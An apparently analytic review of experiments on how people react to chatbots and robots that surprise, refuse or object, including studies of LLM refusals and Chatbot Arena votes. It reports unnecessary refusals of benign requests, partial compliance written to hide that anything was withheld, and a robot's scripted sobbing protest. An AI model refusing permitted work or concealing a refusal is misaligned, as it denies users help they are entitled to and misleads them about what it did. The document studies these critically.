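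In ordinary use, the link between expectations and satisfaction looks weak. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) asked people searching for information with a chatbot whether its responses met their expectations. The share of responses that exceeded expectations correlated with satisfaction (0.169) and with how successful people thought they had been (0.15). The share that fell short correlated negatively with satisfaction (−0.143). Frequent ChatGPT users were more likely to say that a response met or exceeded their expectations, perhaps because they had learned what to ask for.

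A chatbot's appearance can also raise expectations that its conversation doesn't meet. Penn State reported on an experiment in which 141 people used a shop's live chat while shopping for a digital camera for a friend's birthday. The researchers created eight versions of the chat by varying three factors, including how human the chatbot seemed and how interactive it was. Seeming human could make a less interactive chatbot more disappointing. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, said that high interactivity could make up for an impersonal appearance.

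### Reply speed and experience

Lufthansa once slowed down its chatbot Mildred because customers complained that it answered too fast. Other chatbot designers insisted on instant replies, and experiments had supported both sides. A laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe, Germany, tested whether users' past experience explained the disagreement. People who had only chatted with humans might expect a pause, while people who had used chatbots might not.

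The 202 participants, all from a student pool, asked a chatbot whether a different mobile phone plan would save them money. It replied either almost instantly (after 0.2 to 0.4 seconds) or after an average of 2.3 seconds. The dialogue was otherwise the same. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's social presence, meaning how much it gave them a sense of human contact, on a seven-point scale.

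Students who had never used a chatbot rated the slower one 0.69 points higher than the instant one, while students with experience rated it 0.51 points lower. The two groups rated the slow chatbot about equally, but experienced students rated the instant one 1.13 points higher than newcomers did. Through its effect on social presence, the delay raised newcomers' willingness to use the chatbot again by an estimated 0.45 points and lowered that of experienced students by 0.15.

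This fits the theory well, since the same pause had opposite effects on people who probably expected different things. But the researchers inferred those expectations from participants' experience. They did not ask how fast a reply participants expected, because that would have drawn attention to the chatbot's speed. They also could not assign experience at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they already liked chatbots.

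### Scripts or expectation violations?

*Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations* (Lew and Walther, 2022) challenges the theory most directly, comparing it with a rival idea drawn from Schank and Abelson's script theory and the work of Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon. Nass and Moon argued in 2000 that people mindlessly apply the scripts of human conversation to computers, especially computers that use natural language and do jobs that humans used to do. If they are right, people should give a chatbot as much credit as a person for a good reply. If expectation violations matter more, the credit should depend on what people expected of the sender.

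Earlier findings suggested that people expect different things from humans and artificial agents. Lew and Walther cite research in which people became more annoyed with uncooperative humans than with uncooperative robots. They also describe a 2011 experiment in which people rated artificial agents higher when the researchers had set expectations at the start and the agent met them than when the researchers had set none. Setting expectations made no difference to how people rated human partners.

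In their pilot study, 97 Americans imagined an online chat with a salesperson and with a chatbot, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they expected certain behaviours from each. Participants expected the salesperson to pay more attention to them as individuals and to what they had said (an average of 5.76 against 4.26 for the chatbot, a large gap of 0.87 standard deviations). They expected more canned replies from the chatbot, by a similar margin, and somewhat faster replies (5.63 against 5.17, or 0.33 standard deviations).

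The questions did not separate predictive from prescriptive expectations, so a high score for listening may mean that respondents think salespeople do listen or that they should.

For the main experiment, 258 other people watched a simulated chat on an online shoe shop's website. A customer whose company had moved him to Singapore was having trouble finding shoes in size 10E. Half the participants read that the representative, Ro, was an employee, and half that it was a chatbot. Ro's replies also varied in how "contingent" they were, meaning how much they drew on what the customer had already said. In the more contingent version, Ro mentioned Singapore and the shoe size and acknowledged the customer's disappointment. In the less contingent version, Ro talked about regions in general and suggested that the customer contact his local team. Ro took 8 seconds to answer in the fast versions and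 40 seconds in the slow ones.

The expectation view predicted that an attentive chatbot would score higher than an equally attentive human, because it would be a pleasant surprise, and that a slow chatbot would score lower than an equally slow human, because it would be an unpleasant one. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Version of Ro | Competence | Trustworthiness | Goodwill | Task attraction | Social attraction |
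|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More contingent, fast | 5.13 | 5.73 | 5.21 | 5.19 | 4.48 |
| More contingent, slow | 3.92 | 4.86 | 4.12 | 3.79 | 3.40 |
| Less contingent, fast | 4.13 | 4.54 | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.56 |
| Less contingent, slow | 3.96 | 4.54 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 3.19 |
| All "human" versions | 4.35 | 5.01 | 4.27 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| All "chatbot" versions | 4.24 | 4.85 | 4.21 | 4.09 | 3.30 |

The results supported neither prediction. Ro was rated best when it was fast and attentive, whether participants thought it was a human or a chatbot, and ratings for the other three combinations hardly differed. The interaction between attentiveness and speed had fairly small effects. Its partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain, was 0.026 to 0.039 for the three measures of credibility and 0.047 for task attraction.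 Ro's supposed identity had no significant effect on credibility or task attraction, and it did not interact with Ro's behaviour on any measure.

Identity did affect social attraction, which covers questions such as whether Ro could be a friend. The human scored higher than the chatbot however Ro behaved (partial eta squared = 0.070), which neither view had predicted. Lew and Walther suggest that people judge a chatbot's work on its quality, but are less willing to see it as a friend because it is a machine.

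They conclude that scripts explain the results better than expectation violations do. However, the results only partly fit the scripts view. Under that view, attentive replies should have helped by themselves, but they helped only when they were also fast. Chatbots also scored lower on social attraction, which goes against the idea that people treat machines just like humans.

How the researchers screened participants makes the lack of an identity effect more convincing. They recruited 485 people and removed the 115 who could not correctly recall whether the customer had talked to a human or a chatbot. The remaining participants knew which one they were judging, so an effect of identity should have been easier to find.

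Lew and Walther give several reasons why the experiment may still have missed an effect of violated expectations:

- They chose the delays by human standards. Eight seconds may have seemed slow for a chatbot, and 40 seconds may be unacceptable from anyone in a shop chat.
- Participants watched someone else's chat. They might have compared Ro with their expectations more closely if they had been chatting themselves.
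- Only the pilot measured expectations, so the people in the main experiment may not have had the expectations that it found.
- A customer service representative means little to most people, so Ro's reward valence may have been too low for the theory's effects to appear.
- The customer bought nothing, and this outcome may have lowered ratings whatever Ro did.

The problem with the delays looks the most serious. In Karlsruhe, a delay of 2.3 seconds reduced experienced users' sense of human contact. If 8 seconds also seemed slow for a chatbot, both of Ro's speeds were slower than participants expected. This does not explain the other failed prediction, because the pilot had found a large difference in how much attention people expected from chatbots and humans.

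Lew and Walther doubt that their sample was too small, because it was large enough to reveal the interaction between attentiveness and speed. An equally large interaction with identity would probably have shown up too, but they could have missed a smaller one. Their experiment shows that the quality of a reply can matter much more than surprise at who sent it. Expectations can still matter, since Rheu's expert label made generic replies do more damage.

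### Labels that raise both expectations and value

Almost none of these experiments manipulated communicator reward valence. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, came closest. They argued that people may value a health assistant more if it has a professional label. In December 2025, 491 participants, most of them from a Chinese research platform, read about either "DocAI", a system trained for medical consultation, or "ChatAI", a general-purpose system. The text stressed either the benefits or the risks of using AI for health questions. It ended with an earlier user's report that the system had done better or worse than expected.

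A good report from an earlier user improved participants' attitude to using the system (partial eta squared 0.093), as did the professional label, DocAI, compared with ChatAI (0.053). The label and the report also interacted (0.022). When the text stressed risks and the earlier user was pleasantly surprised, attitudes were 1.21 points higher for DocAI than for ChatAI. The label had little or no effect on attitudes in the other three combinations of text and report. When the text stressed risks and the earlier user was disappointed, the label made practically no difference to whether participants intended to use the system.

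The professional label therefore made favourable reports more persuasive but did not soften the effect of unfavourable ones. This doesn't refute Burgoon, who expects reward valence to matter most when an act is ambiguous, because a report of vague answers and missing warnings is unambiguous. The evidence is also indirect, since participants only read about somebody else's surprise and used neither system themselves. The three-way interactions behind these comparisons were tiny, at 0.008 to 0.009, and the one for intended use was at the usual threshold of statistical significance.

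Labels don't cleanly test reward valence because they also raise expectations, as months of good service do. In Rheu's experiment, the resulting disappointment outweighed any benefit of the doubt. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give people a chatbot that had already helped them either a great deal or very little, then tell both groups exactly what it would do next.

An expert label may also reduce what users contribute. Jingbo Meng, one of Rheu's co-authors, analysed 1,232 statements from 114 conversations in which people sought support from a human or a chatbot. People discussed their problems in more detail with humans. Kulberg reports in *Research shows human conversations offer value beyond chatbots* that they were also less likely to explain their problem to an "expert" chatbot than to a "novice" one. They may have assumed that an expert needed less explanation. An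 assistant given less detail about a problem is more likely to give generic advice, which disappoints people most when it comes from an expert.

Meng's analysis measured what users did, whereas most of the other experiments asked for ratings. *Trapped by Expectations* also looked at behaviour, and found that when the chatbot did not meet people's expectations, they tended to elaborate on their request instead of changing their approach. This may not have been effective, but it still gave the chatbot more information.

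Few of the experiments asked participants beforehand what they expected. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did, and Liu and Zhang recorded existing expectations but used them only as a statistical control. Rheu's team and Grimes and colleagues tried to create expectations by telling people what they were talking to. This method is sound if people believe what they are told, but a participant who has used many bad chatbots may not expect much from one labelled an expert.

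### Poor service and unwelcome truths

Nearly all of these experiments varied the agent's competence or social behaviour. Some newer ones concern style alone. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), an AI representative made small talk about the flu season before turning to the customer's business. The small talk backfired, and the researchers tested whether it reduced satisfaction by violating expectations and making the conversation awkward. In *When Humor Backfires*, Rose and Raff (2025) found in two experiments that humour at odds with a device's role, such as providing security, reduced people's trust in the device and their intention to use it.

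A company can remove a chatbot's jokes and small talk, or train a clumsy chatbot to respond more attentively, without withholding anything users need to know. People who give a generic answer a low rating are reacting sensibly to poor service, and their ratings are weak evidence of how they would respond to a sound correction or a justified refusal.

The shoe-shop chat comes closer to this problem than the others, although the researchers did not design it for that purpose. In every version, Ro admits that it can't see the stock the customer needs, and the customer doesn't get his shoes. Participants still rated the fast, attentive Ro 5.73 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.54 for an equally fast but less attentive Ro. People can evidently trust a representative who has only bad news, at least if the reply shows that the representative has listened. But Ro did not find the shoes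 in any version, so the experiment can't show how much the bad news itself reduced trust, and the participants did not need the shoes themselves.

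## Experiments on robots that surprise, refuse or object

Researchers have manipulated reward valence more directly with robots than with chatbots. They have also had robots refuse improper requests, protest against orders and ask people to give way, so some of these experiments come closer to testing behaviour that is correct but unwelcome.

### A future assistant or a future competitor

Horstmann and Krämer (2020), in *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot*, introduced 162 people, nearly all of them students, to Nao, a small humanoid robot. Before meeting it, everyone read that Nao had excellent conversational skills. Some then read that it would take over many human tasks because it could do them better, while others read that it would help people with tiring tasks. The researchers assumed that people would find a future assistant more rewarding to deal with than a future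 competitor.

Each participant then spent some time alone with Nao, while an experimenter secretly controlled it from the next room. Nao guessed which of 32 celebrities and fictional characters the participant had in mind, and the two then asked each other personal questions. Nao conversed fluently with some participants, but with others it made grammatical mistakes, misunderstood several answers and at times could understand only "yes" or "no".

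The researchers estimated the effects with a structural equation model, which fits several relationships to the data at once. In the standardised coefficients below, 0 means no relationship and a larger number means a stronger one.

| Rating | Effect of high skill | Effect of the assistant role | Skill and role combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's sociability | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Robot's competence | 0.28 | 0.12 (not significant) | −0.02 |
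| The interaction as a whole (indirect effect) | 0.41 | 0.15 (p = 0.067) | 0.00 |

The first two skill coefficients in the article may be swapped. On one pair of five-point scales, skill raised competence ratings from 3.38 to 4.03 but sociability ratings only from 3.97 to 4.32. Whichever order is correct, skill affected both ratings more than role did.

Horstmann and Krämer had also predicted that high skill would count against a competitor, because a capable rival is more threatening. The coefficients in the last column are close to zero, so the results did not support this prediction. The researchers suggest that this was because participants experienced Nao's behaviour directly, while its future role seemed remote. With this sample, the study would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized effect, but it had only a 24% chance of detecting a small one.

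They conclude that a robot's behaviour matters more than what people expect of it, which holds for expectations about its future role. But all the participants had read that Nao was a skilful talker, and no group expected a clumsy one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from that of a bad conversation. It is also a weak test of reward valence, because a robot that keeps misunderstanding people is unambiguously a poor conversationalist, whatever job it may do later.

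*When a Robot Violates Expectations* (2020), a short conference paper by the same researchers, used a small part of the same data, so it doesn't count as a second test. That early analysis suggested that the robot's role affected how people rated the interaction, but the effect was not statistically significant in the full model.

A later experiment tested a situation closer to an unwelcome correction. In *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, Horstmann and Krämer (2022) asked 394 people online to judge Pepper, a larger humanoid robot, which gave either friendly or harsh feedback during a quiz. They again described the robot as a future assistant or competitor, and told participants either that Pepper produced the feedback itself or that programmers had written it in advance.

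This time the researchers predicted that harsh feedback would hurt the assistant more in the rewarding role, because people hold a rewarding partner to a higher standard. In the first experiment they had expected that role to help the assistant, and Burgoon's theory allows both predictions.

Of the three things the researchers varied, only the tone of the feedback directly affected how sociable Pepper seemed and how people rated the interaction. Participants held Pepper less responsible for feedback that programmers had written, but this did not directly make it seem more sociable. The researchers compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Blaming a refusal on the developer's rules may therefore improve users' opinion of an assistant less than the developer hopes. However, Pepper's negative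 feedback was harsh, so participants may have minded the harshness more than the criticism.

Expectancy violations theory should apply better to an unexpected touch, because a touch can mean many things. In *Using Expectancy Violations Theory to Understand Robot Touch Interpretation* (2020), 142 people online judged a robot's touch that came either after an error or without one. The robot had either an animated face or a blank screen. People rated the blank-screen robot's touch more positively after an error, and their comments gave the touch a wide range of meanings. The face is a poor stand-in for reward valence, since people may not find an animated robot more rewarding than a blank one.

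### Refusing an improper request

*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) argues that robots must be able to reject commands that could harm people. It treats when to reject a command and how to phrase the rejection as separate problems. Most experiments on robots' refusals study phrasing, and start from politeness theory's idea that a refusal threatens the hearer's face.

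Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) proposed in *Tact in Noncompliance* that a refusal should threaten face in proportion to how bad the request is. In their videos, the robot Pepper teaches two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks Pepper for a hint about how to win or asks it to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper either asks whether the student is sure about the request or rebukes them: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" The researchers analysed ratings from 58 Americans, who each watched all four combinations of request and response.

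Participants found the rebuke much too harsh a reply to the request for a hint. The Bayes factor for this result, which measures how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, was about 89,000. The other results were in the direction the researchers expected, but their Bayes factors were only 1.4 to 3. Participants seemed to find the question about right for the hint but too mild for the wallet, and the rebuke about right for the wallet.

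Pepper's likeability clearly fell in only one of the four combinations, when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint. The mild question about the wallet did no measurable damage, so Jackson and colleagues advise designers to err towards gentler refusals. The rebuke had no compensating benefit, since Pepper's reply did not affect how wrong participants thought each request was.

These results are weaker evidence for proportionate replies than the researchers suggest. If people liked a robot for matching its reply to the offence, they should have liked it more for a rebuke than for a question after the wallet request, and less after the hint. But the model that best fitted the likeability ratings added the effects of request and reply, with no extra effect for a good match. Pepper also never did what the student asked, so the experiment can't show how a refusal compares with obedience.

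In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) put 31 participants, recruited at a university, in the position of someone a robot refuses. Each participant played Riley, who is building a circuit with a robot and a colleague called Sam. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to hand over Sam's pay code, take five minutes off the team's recorded time, agree that Sam is unqualified, and play a harmless prank on him. Each participant heard four different replies to each kind of request.

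In *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2026), Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 200 people, most of them in North America. Each person watched videos of four of the sixteen combinations. The table shows average ratings from both experiments on seven-point scales. "Effective" means likely to deal with what was improper about the request.

| Robot's reply | Effective, 2024 | Effective, 2026 | Appropriate, 2024 | Appropriate, 2026 |
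|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt: calls the request wrong and unacceptable | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.11 | 5.76 |
| Formal: apologises and says the team doesn't ask such things | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.85 | 6.14 |
| Familiar: calls Riley "friend" and teases him | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
| Vague: expresses surprise at the request | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.62 | 5.14 |

Participants found the formal refusal the most polite and the most appropriate, and nearly as effective as the blunt one. They found the robot's vague hint less polite than its formal refusal, although between people a hint is supposed to be the gentlest way to express disapproval.

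In both experiments, participants rated how well the harshness of a reply fitted the request. The ratings were strong evidence against the idea that harsher replies suit worse requests. The researchers suspect that their requests were too similar in seriousness, because they included nothing as bad as hate speech or a slap. They still recommend "bounded proportionality", in which a robot answers serious offences bluntly and milder ones formally, and avoids indirect language.

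The evidence for avoiding indirect language is stronger than the evidence for switching between the formal and blunt styles. In 2024, participants rated the formal reply at least as appropriate as the blunt one for every request, including the request for the pay code (5.87 against 5.77). They rated it much more appropriate when Riley disparaged Sam (5.68 against 4.45). A developer who always used the formal reply would therefore lose little, except perhaps some effectiveness against cheating (5.03 against 5.84 for the blunt reply).

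People may have liked the direct replies for reasons other than their directness. Those two replies were also more formal, and they made it obvious that the robot would not help. In the vague reply, the robot never said no, and one participant in the replication wondered how a teammate was supposed to know whether it meant yes or no. Text assistants may differ, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred partial compliance, which also avoids an open refusal.

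These three experiments varied the request and the reply, but never whether the robot had previously been helpful, pleasant or useful, so they provide evidence about wording but very little about reward valence. The closest evidence on reward valence comes from written comments in the replication. About 20 participants raised questions about data and surveillance, including whether the robot would report Riley to someone else. Others asked whether it had any authority over the team. A robot that could report a worker to a supervisor would probably have a lower reward valence, even if it refused politely.

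### Protesting against an order

A robot can also object to an order without refusing outright. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014), Briggs and Scheutz asked students to command a Nao robot to knock down three towers of aluminium cans. The instructions required students to topple at least one tower and encouraged them to topple more. Just before the task, each student saw Nao place the last can on the red tower, raise its arms in triumph and say how proud it was.

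Nao obeyed every order from some students, but protested when others told it to knock down the red tower. It first said that it had just built the tower, then that it had worked hard on it. At the third order it said "Please, no!", knelt and made sobbing noises. At the fourth it walked slowly towards the tower with its head down.

All ten students with the obedient robot had it knock down the red tower, compared with six of the ten whose robot protested. The published p-value of 0.043 comes from a one-sided test, which counts an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test gives 0.087, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. The researchers later tested 13 more students with the same protest and 14 with a robot that protested on behalf of another robot, which had built the tower. Seven or eight of the 13 left the tower standing (the article gives both figures), as did seven of the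 14. The later tests had no obedient robot for comparison, but they make it less likely that the first result was due to chance.

In the first experiment, students rated the protesting robot less cooperative than the obedient one (6.1 against 8.7 out of 9) and were much less comfortable ordering it to knock down the red tower (5.0 against 8.5). But they thought it understood far more (7.9 against 4.1). Some tried to bargain, and one offered to help rebuild the tower, although the instructions listed only four commands that Nao could understand. A robot that objects can therefore seem less cooperative and still draw people into a fuller conversation.

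Nao's protest was not correct in the sense used here. Knocking over cans hurts nobody, and the sobbing was a scripted performance that would fail a standard of honesty. Briggs and Scheutz warn that emotional displays could steer people in harmful ways. Their experiment shows that a machine's objection can change what people do, but it can't show whether a calm, well-founded one would work as well.

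The two later groups provide no clear evidence on reward valence, because students rated the robot after making their decisions. Those who spared the tower rated the robot more cooperative than those who did not (7.7 against 5.7) and less annoying (1.6 against 3.4). But a student who had just overruled a robot four times had good reason to find it annoying, so the decision could have caused the dislike.

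### Asking a person to give way

In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that asks a person for something. In their online experiment, 335 people imagined waiting with heavy shopping for a lift when a delivery robot arrived. The lift had room for only one of them. Some participants had read that the robot would give priority to humans, and others that it would not always do so and had a "dominant" manner. On average, the first group estimated a 30% chance that the robot would go first, and the second group estimated 75%.

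Participants first went through the situation with a silent robot. In the next round, the robot either politely asked to go first or ordered participants to let it go first, explaining that the food was getting cold. Participants then chose who should take the lift, and finally saw a video of the robot waiting or going in. The choice had a small real consequence, because anyone who let the robot go first had to wait 30 seconds before continuing.

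The table shows how many people chose to let the robot go first. The figures in brackets show how many of the same people did so when the robot was silent.

| Expected the robot to | Then saw it | After a polite request | After a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 68% (38%) | 50% (34%) |
| Go first | Go first | 83% (48%) | 65% (40%) |
| Wait | Go first | 62% (34%) | 56% (34%) |

People yielded to the robot more often when it asked, but everyone met the silent robot first, so some of the increase could come from repeating the task. They yielded most often when they expected the robot to go first and it asked politely.

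The percentages do not clearly support Babel and colleagues' conclusion that expectations matter more than wording. After a polite request, people who expected the robot to go first gave way 15 to 21 percentage points more often than those who expected it to wait. The effect of wording was about as large among people who expected the robot to go first, who gave way 18 points more often after a polite request than after a command. None of the three differences between a polite request and a command was statistically significant, but all favoured politeness, so the researchers may have missed a modest effect.

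People's opinions of the robot did not always match their behaviour. They accepted it less when it gave a command or went in first, and a polite request did not make up for going first when they had expected it to wait. When a silent robot went first against their expectations, people accepted it less, but this made no difference to how many let it go ahead.

People who wanted the lift for themselves and saw the robot take it anyway reacted most strongly. When the robot had asked politely, they gave it an average acceptance score of −1.20, compared with 0.42 among those who had let it go first. An assistant that asks for permission and then ignores the answer could cause similar resentment.

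This experiment tests predictive expectations and provides little evidence about reward valence. People who expected the robot to push ahead gave way more often, which offers some support for warning people about unwelcome behaviour in advance. But they may have given way because they thought resisting a "dominant" robot was pointless, not because they trusted it. The robot was also not clearly in the right, because a hot meal does not obviously take precedence over a person with heavy shopping.

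People also seem less willing to give way to a robot than to a person. Participants imagined a human courier behaving the same way as the robot, and in three of the six groups they were significantly more willing to let the human go first. For example, in the group whose robot asked politely and then waited, 86% would have let a human go first and 68% let the robot. This comparison is rough because participants saw the robot on video but only imagined the courier.

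### Mistakes by lively robots

People react differently to a robot's mistakes than to its refusals. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 young men talked and made decisions with the robot Pepper. Sometimes Pepper gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. It nodded, gestured and made eye contact with some participants but stayed still with others.

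Whether the robot was lively or motionless, its mistakes reduced participants' trust in it and its influence on their decisions. But their brain activity, which the researchers monitored with a sensor worn on the forehead, differed between the two versions. When the lively robot made mistakes, activity rose in two regions, one that responds to broken expectations and one that helps people work out what others intend. Activity in the two regions also became more closely coordinated, which predicted a rise in the hormone oxytocin. Men with more oxytocin trusted the robot less and took its advice less often, although the hormone is best known for its role in bonding. This coordinated activity did not appear with the motionless robot.

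The researchers conclude that people treat a lively robot's mistake as a social offence and a motionless robot's as a malfunction. That is plausible, but brain activity is indirect evidence of what someone is thinking, and trust fell in both groups. The study shows more clearly that lively behaviour did not protect the robot's reputation, although designers often assume it will. This is evidence against the idea that people forgive a rewarding communicator more readily. The evidence is mild because an animated robot is not necessarily better liked, and an illogical suggestion is hard to interpret charitably.

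Politeness does not seem to compensate for a robot's errors either. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* tested robots that did not look human and found that people trusted incorrect behaviour least. With one of the robots, which was mobile, politeness gave correct behaviour only a marginal advantage.

Pepper's bad advice gave people a sound reason to trust it less, but its refusal to look in a wallet did not. The refusal also did not measurably reduce Pepper's likeability, but people can like a robot without trusting it. The student in the video might agree that Pepper was right to refuse and still never ask it for anything again. Neither Jackson and colleagues nor the two experiments with Riley and Sam measured trust or gave participants a later chance to take the robot's advice. Ayaz and colleagues measured both trust and later use of the robot's advice, but only for a robot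 that was wrong. It therefore remains open whether people trust a robot more or less after it rightly disobeys them.

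## Experiments on refusals by language models

Most experiments on refusals by language models pair written questions with ready-made replies, so researchers can compare several ways of refusing the same request. The most detailed experiment, by Zheng and colleagues, also asked participants whether each reply matched their expectations.

### Five kinds of reply

The 480 participants, all in the United States, each used four chatbots, one for each of dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They picked two topics per chatbot and sent a prepared question on each, such as how vaccines work or how best to gather someone's family history. For each question, they also read a motive to imagine having, which for family history was either genealogical work for a client or collecting material for blackmail. Each participant sent four questions with benign motives and four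 with malicious ones, which produced 3,840 judgments.

GPT-4o had written five replies to each question beforehand. When the user asked for some classic jokes, the replies were roughly as follows:

- The direct refusal gave no reason: "I'm not able to provide jokes right now."
- The explained refusal declined because humour is subjective and might offend.
- The redirection declined to share specific jokes but suggested classic comedy films and books.
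- Partial compliance remarked that humour is centuries old and often relies on wordplay, irony or a surprising punchline. It contained no joke and did not mention leaving any out.
- Full compliance told a joke about atoms.

Some participants got full answers to their benign questions and refusals to their malicious ones, and the others got the reverse. Everyone therefore saw four full answers and one refusal of each kind. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the published coefficients.

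| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use again | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.49 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.28 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.30 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.24 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.51 | 2.72 |

Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. Frustration rose by 2.85 points after a direct refusal and by 1.11 after partial compliance. On every scale, partial compliance worsened ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

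### Did matching expectations cause the satisfaction?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that users react mainly to whether a reply matches their expectations. Their measure of this match had an effect size (eta squared) of 0.733 for satisfaction, 0.613 for willingness to use the chatbot again and 0.391 for frustration. The user's motive had an effect size of 0.023 for helpfulness and practically zero for the other outcomes. The effect sizes overlap, since the ones for satisfaction add up to more than 1 while the whole model explains 78% of the variation.

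However, participants rated both their satisfaction and how well the reply matched their expectations after reading it. Someone annoyed by a refusal may say that it did not meet her expectations even if she had predicted it. The match ratings correlated with satisfaction at 0.85, about as strongly as helpfulness did (0.87), so the question about expectations may have just measured satisfaction. Getting the information could also have raised both ratings, because each correlated at 0.81 with how far participants thought the chatbot had complied.

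The question was about expectations of what information "should be shared", so it measured what participants thought the chatbot ought to share, not what they predicted it would share. It therefore can't show whether a refusal does less harm when the user predicts it, as expectancy violations theory suggests. A separate question, about how far the chatbot should have complied, correlated with satisfaction at only 0.36. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model's behaviour shapes what users think it ought to do, so the reply may partly create the expectation. An experimenter could avoid this problem by telling a random half of participants in advance what the chatbot would decline to do.

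### Benign and malicious motives

Zheng and colleagues' coefficients imply that people with benign motives reacted more negatively to mistaken refusals than people with malicious motives did to correct ones, although they report the opposite. Their model predicts satisfaction from the reply, the motive, the interaction between the two, and whether the chatbot treated the motive wrongly by refusing a benign request or granting a malicious one. Relative to a full answer to a benign request, a direct refusal changes satisfaction by −3.14 − 0.80 = −3.94 if the request is benign and by −3.14 + 0.47 − 0.61 = −3.28 if it is malicious. The published interpretation appears to rest on the interaction term (−0.61) alone.

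| Reply | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0 | −0.33 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.58 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.80 |
| Explained refusal | −3.16 | −2.54 |
| Direct refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 |

People disliked a direct or explained refusal somewhat more when their own motive was benign, but their motive made no difference to how they rated partial compliance.

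Participants only imagined these motives. Someone playing a blackmailer has no use for the information and loses nothing when the chatbot withholds it. The researchers also could not check whether participants stayed in role.

It is also doubtful whether the "correct" refusals were justified. The questions sounded innocent, and GPT-4o wrote the replies without seeing the users' motives. One malicious user asked how vaccines work so that he could write a speech against them. A chatbot that refused to explain vaccines for that reason would wrong nearly everyone else who asked. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to refusals in general than of how they react to justified ones.

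### Bare refusals and refusals on ethical grounds

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about what a model was unable to do and one about what its policies forbade. Participants found a brief denial without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated a reply that diverted them to something else. Zheng and colleagues, who adapted three of their kinds of refusal from this work, also found redirection more satisfying than a bare refusal, though far less satisfying than an answer.

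Both experiments assigned people their requests. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) instead analysed 49,938 votes by people who had asked their own questions on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. A classifier sorted the replies by type. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, refusals on technical grounds won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against ordinary replies.

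Pasch uses Burgoon's theory to explain why ethical refusals did worse. He argues that users expect technical limits, whereas an ethical refusal implies that the model has judged them. This is plausible, but he didn't measure what users expected or how they interpreted the refusals.

Chatbot Arena probably exaggerates the dislike of refusals, because users often see one model refuse a request that the other answers. Many of the refusals may also have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the refused requests, such as those for a light-hearted joke or help with cheating in a video game. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the request and 7% when it had not, so users seldom preferred even the refusals most likely to be justified. Longer refusals won more often, by 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra length, perhaps because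 they gave reasons or alternatives.

### Why partial compliance is contested

Partial compliance may be popular partly because it hides the refusal. Zheng and colleagues write that it creates "an illusion of compliance", and they instructed GPT-4o not to state that it was refusing anything or that its reply had limits. The illusion seems to have worked, since participants rated partial compliance only 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.18 points for a direct refusal. Participants even found it slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, which openly declined and gave a reason.

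The replies about jokes give some indication of how much the concealment matters. Neither the redirection nor the partial reply contained a joke, but the redirection suggested where to find some. Yet across all topics, redirections scored 1.33 points lower on satisfaction than partial replies. Partial replies to other questions may have been more informative, so concealment may not explain the whole difference. A better test would add a sentence such as "I have left out the specific steps" to half of the partial replies and change nothing else.

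A concealed refusal can also prevent users from cooperating. Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller and gets a paragraph about how doses depend on age and weight. She may conclude that no single figure exists. If the assistant had told her it was withholding the figure, she could have explained her job or checked a reference book. She might rate the vague reply higher even though it would leave her worse off.

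Experienced users may also come to see through soft refusals. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews about refusals in mental health conversations. One user said that soft refusals can feel gentler to newcomers but become "camouflaged" over time. She preferred hard refusals because she could tell that something she had said had triggered the system. This is only one user's opinion, but an experiment with single exchanges can't detect the drawback she describes.

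Later accounts of partial compliance can omit this problem. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of refusals, summarises partial compliance as giving safe general information while withholding harmful details. That description would fit replies that admit what they leave out as well as replies that don't.

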